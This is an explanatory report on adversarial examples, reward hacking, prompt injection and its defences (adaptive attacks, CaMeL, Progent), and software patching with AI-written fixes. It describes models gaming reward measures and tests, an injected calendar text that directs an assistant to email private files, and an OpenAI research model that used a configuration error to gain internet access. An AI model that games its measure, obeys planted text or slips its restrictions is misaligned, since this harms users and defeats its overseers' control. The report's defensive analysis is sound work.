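The main defence is *adversarial training*. For each training picture, a program searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's error, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. Researchers compare the resulting models by *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks.

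*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinarily trained models. The table gives the most robust model for each collection.

| Collection and permitted change per input | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
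| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All three records come from one method published in 2024, and the leaderboard listed nothing newer when Bunzel used it in 2026. Somebody may have done better since without submitting a model. Still, more than a decade after researchers first described the problem, the best listed model for photographs gets more than a third of them wrong after changes of under 2% of the brightness range.

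Robustness also reduces a model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. On ImageNet, the most robust model is 12.2 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from differences in the two models' designs. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary model of the same design, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate.

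These figures apply only to small changes spread over the whole picture. A sticker on a stop sign makes large changes to a few pixels, so a high robust accuracy in this table would not show that a car can read the sign.

Some evidence suggested that models with adversarial training also come closer to human vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how close in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models disagreed (one might answer "lion" and the other "race car"), then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

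On pictures designed to make a model disagree with another, its answers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants predicted the same choices at least 85% of the time. The low figures make the models look worse than they are, because the two models always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them agreed with each person, so their average had to be 50%.

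Seventeen other robust models that played no part in making the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These models had become better at resisting small changes, but they still classified pictures differently from people.

### Satisfying the measure instead of the aim

Developers want a model to recognise animals or write well, but they have to train it to raise a number that a program can calculate, such as the share of correct labels or a reward. The model may learn to raise that number without doing what the developers want. In reinforcement learning, researchers call this *reward hacking*. For example, if developers reward a model for writing programs that pass certain tests, it may learn to write programs that recognise the tests and return the expected answers.

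In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tried to make networks more robust by disturbing the numbers that pass between layers during training. Some networks learned to make those numbers so large that the disturbances became negligible by comparison, which satisfied the training measure without making the networks more robust.

In a mild but documented case from 2026, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins because doing so raised their scores in training. The company wanted playful answers, but mentioning a goblin was easier than being witty about a subject such as income tax.

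One can reasonably call this a designer's mistake, because the reward had a specific flaw that OpenAI's staff could have checked for before training. Similarly, a team that knows a model might recognise its tests can keep some of them hidden. Competent developers look for such loopholes and close many of them.

But there are also reasons to expect loopholes no matter who writes the measure. Suppose a reward is the sum of an answer's true quality and an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose reward is 4 points above average will, on average, owe 2 of those points to quality and 2 to error. Choosing the highest-scoring answers therefore selects for error as well as quality, even if the error doesn't systematically favour any kind of answer.

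In this example the measure is still useful, because quality does rise. The measure becomes a problem when the error is easier to increase than the quality. For instance, a model can keep adding mentions of goblins after it can no longer make an answer wittier. The harder developers train on such a reward, the more of the gain is likely to come from the error.

Developers also cannot avoid this by writing down exactly what they want, because they use learned models largely for tasks that nobody knows how to specify. The designers in the relabelling experiment made no obvious mistake, since accuracy on correctly labelled pictures is about as good a measure as anyone could choose. Yet models achieved that accuracy partly by using patterns that people cannot see. Adversarial training adds a second requirement, but Reznik and colleagues found that models can also make progress on it without learning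 to classify as people do.

A particular loophole is often a mistake that somebody could have caught, but the designers are much harder to blame for leaving at least one loophole, because they can check only for the ones they think of.

### Three meanings of "inherent"

People who call these failures inherent may mean that every learned system has them, that today's training methods produce them, or that avoiding them costs more than anyone will pay. If every learned system has them, waiting for better engineers is pointless. Otherwise, better methods or bigger budgets could help.

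The geometric theorems come closest to supporting the first meaning, but they depend on how concentrated real pictures are, which nobody knows. They also apply to any rule that labels every possible picture, including one a programmer wrote by hand. If they apply to photographs, the limit comes from the task and isn't specific to learning.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, have adversarial examples even when their weights are random. A network can therefore be fragile before it has learned anything. But training changes the weights, and the proof does not show that every trained network remains fragile.

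A plausible argument supports the first meaning in the case of reward hacking. Any system that strongly optimises an incomplete measure is liable to exploit what the measure leaves out. The harm depends on the measure and on how strongly the system optimises it, so the argument does not show that every learned system will fail badly.

The evidence is strongest for the second meaning. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network with enough units can in principle represent a function that resists small changes to its input, which a simple weighted sum cannot do. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds this classifier, while ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile, so in this problem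 the fragility is due entirely to the training method.

Schmidt and colleagues' result fits the third meaning, because enough additional examples make a robust model possible in their artificial problem. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations for CIFAR-10 also fits, although Bartoldson and colleagues calculated it for current methods and expect progress to come from better algorithms and designs. Owners can choose now to accept lower everyday accuracy in exchange for robustness, but on ImageNet this gives a robust accuracy of only 62%. Individual flaws in a reward usually take less effort to deal with. For example, OpenAI could have found the goblins before release if someone had thought to count them.

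## Why a language model does not reliably separate instructions from data

In a prompt injection, a model follows a stranger's text as if its user had written it. This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form that expects a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can remove that fault completely, but nobody has found a way to do the same for language models.

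### How a database keeps data out of its commands

Many websites keep their records in a database and look them up with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a visitor types a name into a search box and the site's program looks up that person's email address. A careless programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

If the visitor types Smith, the database receives this:

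`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`

It searches for Smith, as intended. If the visitor types O'Brien, the database receives this:

`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`

The apostrophe now marks the end of the name, so the database treats "Brien" as part of the command instead of as data. This isn't valid SQL, so the database returns an error. The visitor caused this by accident, but an attacker can do it on purpose by typing valid SQL after the apostrophe, and may then be able to read or change the whole database.

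The programmer can instead write the command with a parameter, which is a placeholder for the name:

`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?`

The program sends this command to the database, which interprets it as a search of one table for rows whose name equals a value still to come. The program supplies the name separately, and the database only compares it with the names in the table, never looking for commands inside it. A search for O'Brien now works, and an attacker's text matches no customer's name. The programmer doesn't have to predict what an attacker might type, because the database fixes the structure of the command before it uses the input.

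Programmers still have to do this in every query, and they were slow to adopt the habit. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recalls that SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. It became rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults. The NCSC published his article in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who assumed that prompt injection was much the same problem.

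### How a model reads an email

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message that includes the line "Please send the March figures to Anna before noon." The assistant's software joins the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into one text. It splits this text into tokens, perhaps 400 for the instructions, 10 for the request and 60 for the email, and the model receives them as a single sequence of 470.

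A language model has no separate step that decides which tokens are instructions and which are data. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, and "send" gets the same numbers whether the company, the user or a stranger wrote it. The model then computes the probabilities for the next token from the whole sequence, using the same weights for every part of it.

Software usually puts markers between the parts of a model's input, and developers train models to treat the text after each marker differently. But the markers are tokens too, and they affect the answer only through the weights. Training makes the model likely to treat an email as data, just as it makes "Paris" likely after "The capital of France is". A placeholder in a database query doesn't depend on likelihood, because it determines which part of the database's code handles the value.

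A programmer could not easily write a rule that picks out the instructions either. The line about the March figures is an instruction, but the sender addressed it to the user, so the assistant should mention it in the summary and send nothing. If the user had written "Deal with this message for me", the assistant should perhaps send the figures, although the email is identical. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that SQL has a grammar that lets a program tell code from data, whereas natural language has no such grammar.

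*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine leading models of the time and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for distinguishing instructions from data. Placing the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message did not make the models distinguish them. Neither rewording the prompts nor training the models further produced a model that both separated the two reliably and remained very useful.

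*ASIDE* (2025) describes an attempt to build the distinction into the model's structure by making the numbers that represent a word depend on whether the word belongs to the instructions or to the data. The software that assembles the text can usually supply that information, and an attacker who only writes an email can't alter it. However, training still determines how the model uses the information, so a model might follow an instruction in an email even when the email is marked as data. Such a design could make prompt injection much rarer, but it would not give the assurance that a parameterised query gives.

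### The NCSC's argument

David C argues that defences such as detecting attacks, marking the data and training models to give priority to instructions try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that programmers can prevent SQL injection. OpenAI, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, similarly says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

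He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more access than the person using it and can be tricked into using that access on the person's behalf. For example, if a backup program can read every file in a company, an employee with no access to the payroll might get it to copy the payroll into his own folder. Programmers can fix this by having the program check the employee's permissions first. A language model is harder to fix because it can't reliably tell whose request it is carrying out.

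David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain the use of every tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary code that does not rely on a model's judgement. He recommends a rule from an online discussion that while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more access than that person would. An agent that reads email from strangers could then access only what a stranger is allowed to access. He says owners should also log what the model does, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed attempts may reveal the attack. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

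His technical argument rules out one kind of assurance for today's models. A programmer can read a parameterised query and know, without testing a single attack, that no name will break it, but nobody can read a model's weights and know the same about emails. The argument doesn't prove that prompt injection will remain common, because people also receive instructions and other information through the same ears, and they usually know whose orders to follow.

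Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) repeats Schneier's claim that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, this time without limiting it to today's models, and adds that blocking specific cases is getting much easier. A reader replied that the paper behind the impossibility claim is about jailbreaks and that models with a different architecture might avoid the problem. The objection seems fair because the argument from a single sequence of tokens applies only to models that read their input that way.

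### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who wants the model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker is whoever planted the text, and the user is typically the victim.

Writers define prompt injection differently. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) also include the case of a customer who manipulates a car dealer's chatbot into offering a large discount, where the user is the attacker and the dealer is the victim.

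The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking affects which defences can work. An email assistant's software can identify an email as external, so it can restrict what the model may do after reading it. In a jailbreak, the hostile text comes from the person the system is supposed to serve, and the harm often comes from the answer itself. Taking away the model's access to email and files doesn't stop it from explaining how to make a weapon, so developers have to rely much more on the model's refusals and on filters.

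### Attackers who adapt

Researchers commonly test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can find out how the defence works and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using attackers who adapted to each defence.

They used four kinds of attack. One calculates how changes to the text would affect the model's output, much as researchers do to make adversarial examples. Another trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones. A third, which they call search, uses a language model to vary the more promising attempts over many rounds. For the fourth, more than 500 people competed in an attack contest. The researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand.

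| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the prompt to keep the model on its task or stop harmful answers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for all three |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
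| Checks the model's behaviour with a hidden test | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for instance, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed collection but 96% of adaptive attacks. When the researchers compared the search program with human contestants on a selection of tasks, the program succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

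These rates don't mean that more than nine in ten hostile emails will succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who could see the results and revise the text. When they attacked the detectors, their program also received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider may not have. They were testing whether the defences could be broken at all, and they say the numbers aren't comparable between defences. Detectors may still be worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. But the results are strong evidence that a low score on a fixed collection of attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will fare against a determined attacker.

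Newer tests support this conclusion. *AutoDojo* (2026) adapts its attacks automatically, using few queries. In its most striking result, on one OpenAI model, PIGuard blocked every attack in the fixed collection but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used more than 20,000 attacks to try to extract secrets from a model under nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in the application's ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but a secret is unusually easy to protect this way because the programmer knows in advance exactly what must not appear, which is not the case with misleading summaries.

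### What repeated attempts do

Even a small chance of success becomes large if an attacker can try often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If *p* is reduced to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance.

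Real attempts are not independent. The table compares this formula with test results from Gray Swan, a security company. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for that model, and Schneier on Security gives those for the two newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Success if independent | Measured success |
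|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could come from one situation in a hundred where every attack works and 99 where none does. A hundred attempts in the same situation would then be no more likely to succeed than one. Repetition mostly helps an attacker in situations where attacks work only some of the time.

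VentureBeat reports a large difference of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

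Other forms of dependence can raise or lower an attacker's chances. The attacker may learn from failed attempts and do better on later ones, or a defender may notice the failures and block further attempts. An attacker can also send a single text to many people. If a million agents read it and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, an average of 2,000 agents will do what the attacker wants, even if the attempts aren't independent.

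The best recent results are for agents that use a web browser. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, none of the attacks in 129 test scenarios succeeded against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards, the success rate was 3.70% when the model reasoned before acting, down from 31.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This is progress, but if the true success rate were 2%, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still show no successes about 7% of the time. The result also covers only the attacks that the testers used.

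### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

Engineers can also design around the weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. These designs make the agent less general.

In the strictest design, the model only translates a request into one of a few approved actions. A customer service agent might send a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. The model never reads the action's result, so hostile text in the order records can't reach it.

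Other tasks require a model to read untrusted material. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among thousands of files and email them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model can read each file and answer only yes or no when asked if it is an invoice. Ordinary code checks that the answer is yes or no. Malicious instructions in a file can still cause that file to be sent to the accounts department, but they can't make the agent send other files to a stranger.

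The software behind a customer service chatbot can delete the customer's message after turning it into a database query. The model then writes its answer from the search results alone, so a customer's argument for a huge discount no longer influences the offer.

More flexible designs divide the work between two models. One sees the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, takes this approach furthest by having the planning model write a short program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. With CaMeL's checks added, the task would go roughly as follows:

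1. The planning model reads the request and writes a program with three steps: get today's calendar entries, have the other model format them, and email the result to John Doe's address. It has not seen the calendar.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the entries. Somebody outside the company has sent an invitation with hidden text telling the assistant to email private files to another address.
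3. The second model reads the entries in order to format them. The hidden text may well fool it, but this model has no way to open a file or send an email. It can only return text.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. Before sending the email, it checks this record against the owner's rules. The address came from the user's request, so the rules allow it.
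5. The email goes to John Doe. No private files go anywhere, because the program has no step that sends them.

This resembles the parameterised query because the planning model fixes the program's structure before any untrusted text arrives, and the text can only fill a place in that structure. But a database just compares a name with other names, whereas here a language model still reads the entries and writes something based on them. The hidden text could therefore change the schedule John Doe receives, perhaps by moving a meeting to the wrong time.

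Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks and 629 security tests. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and none of the injection attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

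*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built by Microsoft researchers. FIDES labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, then applies fixed rules that determine which actions the data may affect. It can also hide selected information from the planning model. The researchers found that this widened the range of tasks an agent could complete securely.

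### What these designs leave open

CaMeL is not designed to protect text that people will read. If a hostile document leads a model to write a misleading summary, the agent has taken no forbidden action, but a person who believes the summary may make a bad decision.

Information can also leak indirectly. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in its own system. In one, an attacker makes the program stop with an error if private data meets a certain condition. Someone who can see whether the program stopped then learns something about the data, even though the program never sent it. Closing every leak of this type would require the interpreter to track much more than where each value came from.

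Some tasks require untrusted text to determine the action. A user may tell an assistant to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, in which case the stranger who wrote the email is supposed to influence what the assistant does. CaMeL asks the user for approval in such cases, but people who receive many requests tend to approve them without looking closely. The rules also depend on correct labels. If a user copies a paragraph from a hostile website into a request, the system will treat the attacker's words as the user's own.

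Nobody has yet tested these designs as severely as Nasr and colleagues tested 12 other defences. Those 12 did not include CaMeL, which five of the researchers had helped to design. Narisetty and colleagues have begun such testing with Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of permissions. They wrote an attack on its most vulnerable part, a language model that can extend the permissions during a task.

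Without Progent, ordinary injections succeeded in 25.8% of tests. With it, they succeeded in 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded in only 2.6%. The adapted attack may have been a poor one, because disguising the harmful action as a routine step may have made the agent less likely to carry it out. The researchers used a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and did not try the stronger automated methods. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type, and nobody has peer-reviewed their results.

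In this test, the defence reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A third of the tests, those involving email and calendars, also provide little evidence about Progent, because no injection succeeded in them even without a defence. The researchers examined one of these tasks, in which the user only wanted a summary of appointments, and found that the model read the injected text but ignored it.

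### A property of the model and a choice of design

Today's language models, including those from competing companies, tend to follow hostile text. Further training has made this rarer but has not eliminated it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all revealed every secret they held when they had only their default protection.

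How much damage a fooled model does depends largely on the system's design. The same model can email private files to a stranger in one system and only garble a schedule in another. The safer system limits each program's access, which is a familiar precaution, and also follows a principle that Narisetty and colleagues trace to the 1970s, that untrustworthy data must not control important actions. A team that lets a model read strangers' emails and make payments, with no check in between, has therefore failed to follow a known practice.

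But even competent designers can't always protect a system without limiting its task. If an agent has to act on what strangers write, or if people will rely on its summaries, the system's security depends partly on the model's judgement. The owner can narrow the task, ask a person to approve each action or accept some risk. With today's models, no surrounding software can guarantee that untrusted text won't mislead an agent that is free to act on it.

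## Updating software: what a patch fixes and how long it takes

Regular updates can fix mistakes in the software around a model. But someone has to discover each mistake first, and attackers can exploit it on every machine that has not yet received the patch.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a program that passes users' requests to a language model has a vulnerability. Its removal usually takes four steps:

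1. *Discovery.* A researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the program's maintainers. If an attacker finds it first, the maintainers may learn of it only from an attack.
2. *Repair.* The maintainers reproduce the problem, locate its cause and change the code without breaking anything else. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, cite a finding by Google's Project Zero that vendors took 52 days on average to fix a vulnerability in 2021.
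3. *Release.* The maintainers publish a new version. If other products contain a copy of the program, their makers then have to publish new versions too.
4. *Installation.* Each owner hears about the update, tests it, installs it and restarts the program. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, notes that large organisations take longer because an untested update might break their systems.

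An attack can come before or after a patch is released, but the release often makes one easier because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what the mistake was. Releasing a patch therefore protects owners who install it quickly and increases the danger for everyone else.

Owners also have many patches to install. A single release of Node.js, a popular program for running JavaScript on servers, fixed ten vulnerabilities on 21 October 2026, according to *「Node.js」に脆弱性10件* (2026) on the Japanese news site Security NEXT. Other headlines on the site that month reported 1,295 fixes in Oracle's quarterly update and 353 in a new version of the Chrome browser.

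### How many machines remain exposed

Imagine a company with 1,000 servers that all have the same vulnerability. Every 20 days, its staff update half of the servers that are still unpatched. The number exposed *t* days after the release is

1,000 × 0.5^(*t*/20)

The table compares this with a company that works twice as fast, and with one that has lost track of 50 of its servers and never updates them.

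| When the exploit appears | Half every 20 days | Half every 10 days | Half every 20 days, 50 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patch (zero-day) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 1 | 966 | 933 | 968 |
| Day 5 | 841 | 707 | 849 |
| Day 20 | 500 | 250 | 525 |
| Day 60 | 125 | 16 | 169 |

Patching faster helps a lot if attackers need two months to produce an exploit, modestly if they need five days, and not at all against a zero-day.

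The percentage of patched servers can be misleading. On day 60, the first company has updated 87.5% of its servers, but an attacker who scans all of them will find 125 unpatched and may need only one. At this pace, it takes about 200 days for the expected number of exposed servers to fall below one. Real staff would do better than the formula's estimate if they started with the servers that outsiders can reach.

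### The Brotli flaw

A flaw in Brotli, Google's free library for compressing data, shows how a fix can be delayed even after somebody has written it. Brotli's decoder, which restores the original data, has a storage area for eight bytes of input. The decoder should stop with an error when it meets a certain kind of invalid data, but IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps* (2026) explains that it asked for more data and kept adding the incoming bytes to the storage area. From the ninth byte on, they overwrote whatever the program kept next in memory. By choosing those bytes, an attacker could crash the program, read parts of its memory or possibly take control of it.

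A Google engineer corrected the code on 27 February 2026. According to iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js*, he described the change as "detect and report invalid stream earlier" and did not mention security. Google did not publish a new version of Brotli at the time, so other products kept shipping the flawed version for almost eight months. The corrected code was public during that time, so an attacker could have read it and worked out what the flaw was.

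In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and found the Brotli flaw this way. OpenAI says the engineer fixed the cause before anyone knew that it created a vulnerability. If so, the engineer did the programming correctly, and the release was delayed because nobody saw a reason to hurry.

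Google and the Node.js maintainers released fixed versions on 21 October. TechRadar's *Microsoft and others scramble to patch 'HTTP2Shell' flaw* (2026) reports that somebody published a demonstration exploit the next day, and that fixed Python packages followed on 23 October. Microsoft updated .NET, its platform for running applications, on 25 October, according to Clubic's *Node2Shell*. According to Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026), the security firm ELLIO reported on 26 October that its sensors had detected attempts to use the exploit. On 27 October, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

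Attacks were reported five days after the release. At the pace of the first company in the table, 841 of 1,000 Node.js servers would still have been exposed, as would 966 of 1,000 .NET servers, which had had a patch available for only a day. The interval can be this short, but five days is not an estimate of the average. Brotli is in an unusually large number of products, and the flaw received a lot of publicity, which gave both attackers and maintainers a reason to hurry.

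Early attackers also had technical difficulties. TechRadar reports that the first public exploit could run commands only on a deliberately weakened version of Node.js. On ordinary versions, it caused a crash or revealed a little of their memory. The security company Imperva took control of an official version, but only after several attempts. ELLIO says it confirmed that the exploit it saw in real traffic gives an attacker control of vulnerable versions. CISA has not said who the attackers or victims were, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm the attackers did.

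The number of systems at risk is uncertain too. The security firm Wiz found affected software in 91% of cloud environments, according to IBTimes UK, but a vulnerable copy of Brotli is dangerous only if it decompresses data that an attacker controls. Using Brotli to compress its own pages does not by itself put a website at risk.

Many owners would have had trouble finding every copy of the decoder. OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026) explains that it is small and needs no other software, so programmers copied it into databases, programs that display fonts and "plenty of things nobody remembers adding". Each copy needs a separate fix, so an owner who updates only the operating system's copy leaves the one in Node.js vulnerable. After installing the right update, the owner must also restart the program, because the old code keeps running until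 then. The maintainers no longer fix three older lines of Node.js, so users of those lines have to move to a newer one.

Owners who could not update at once could configure their servers to refuse Brotli-compressed requests, but this did not protect programs that fetch compressed pages from other servers. According to the Japanese technology site @IT's *OSを更新しても防げない 「Brotli」に重大脆弱性、Node.jsに潜む“見えない侵入口* (2026), the standard Node.js function for fetching pages decompresses them automatically, and only an update makes it safe. An AI agent that used this function to browse the web would have needed the patch.

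### Whether AI agents can write the patches

Anthropic said that one of its AI models had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to a press report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's essay. Another reader replied from experience that organisations cannot install fixes as fast as people discover flaws, and that his own already had thousands outstanding. These are only blog comments, but the second reader has a point, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, fixed it and installed the fix.

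Fixing software flaws still takes a lot of human work. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a recent effort to find, confirm and fix flaws across the company with its latest models. OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people for it. If AI agents could write reliable patches, maintainers could keep up more easily.

Shen and colleagues examined how good such patches are. One of their examples is a flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which another part of mruby runs. When a function receives 15 or more values, the compiler should pack them into a list, but because of a wrong number in its code, it sometimes passed on 15 values unpacked. The part that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the location of a list and read memory it should not have.

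Mruby's developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check, at the place where the program had crashed, that the value was a list. This stopped the original exploit, but a similar one still worked through another function. Also, if the value was a list, the program treated its contents as the full set of values and gave a wrong answer without warning.

Many of the agents' patches were shallow in this way. On an existing set of 300 repair tasks, OpenAI's programming agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3%, but the test only checked whether the original exploit still caused a crash. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the functions that were running when the program crashed, but the agent edited one of the functions that were running in 64% of these tasks.

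Shen and colleagues also found that, on average, 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the ones that developers had published years before. They take this as a sign that the models had memorised the published patches. When the models worked without tools and saw only the faulty piece of code, the share was 11%. The agents' share may also be higher because an agent with access to the whole project is better at working out the right fix, which is often the same short check that the developers wrote. Similarity alone cannot show which explanation is correct, but if memory does account for much of the agents' success, they will do worse on new flaws, which have no published patch to remember.

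PatchBench is a harder test, built from 213 flaws whose proper fix lies away from where the program crashes. The researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code so that the old patch would no longer fit. A patch had to stop many variants of the exploit, pass the project's own tests and produce the same results on harmless inputs as a patch the researchers had checked by hand.

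Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original exploit in 97.2% of the tasks and all the variants in 81.7%, but it met every requirement in only 59.2%. Across 11 agents, checking only the original exploit overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. All 11 agents failed on 67 of the tasks, and larger budgets did not help. Agents would probably do better on typical flaws, because the researchers deliberately chose ones that are hard to find. The results are still a good reason not to trust a patch just because it stops one attack.

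### Attack and repair on the same flaws

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI agents attack and repair the same software. The researchers used five programs with flaws that had no public description or fix. Some of the flaws were real vulnerabilities that they had reported privately and that nobody had yet patched. They tested seven combinations of model and tools, and an automated grader scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

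| Program | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scores were higher for two programs and attack scores for three. The sizes of the gaps mean little because attacks and repairs have to meet different criteria, and only a repair must keep the program working. The sample was only five programs, which the researchers chose from their own areas of expertise, so it can't show which result is typical. Repair scores were higher throughout in a separate set of cryptographic tasks.

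Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 publicly known memory flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 161 attacks and 175 repairs, a difference that could be due to chance. A repair counted if the program could still be built and the known exploit no longer worked. Shen and colleagues found that this kind of check passes many bad patches, so the number of sound repairs is probably lower.

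The researchers then looked at what happened after a defending agent had stopped the first exploit. They divided the agents' work into intervals during which the software did not change. At least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 intervals, or about 18%. This is not the failure rate for finished patches, because many intervals came from the same session and some covered half-finished work. But the result confirms that stopping the known exploit often leaves the vulnerability in place.

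In another experiment, an attacking agent could read the defender's patch and respond to it. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but it also won whenever the patch broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In one of them, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, and the attacker then read the patch and found a way around it.

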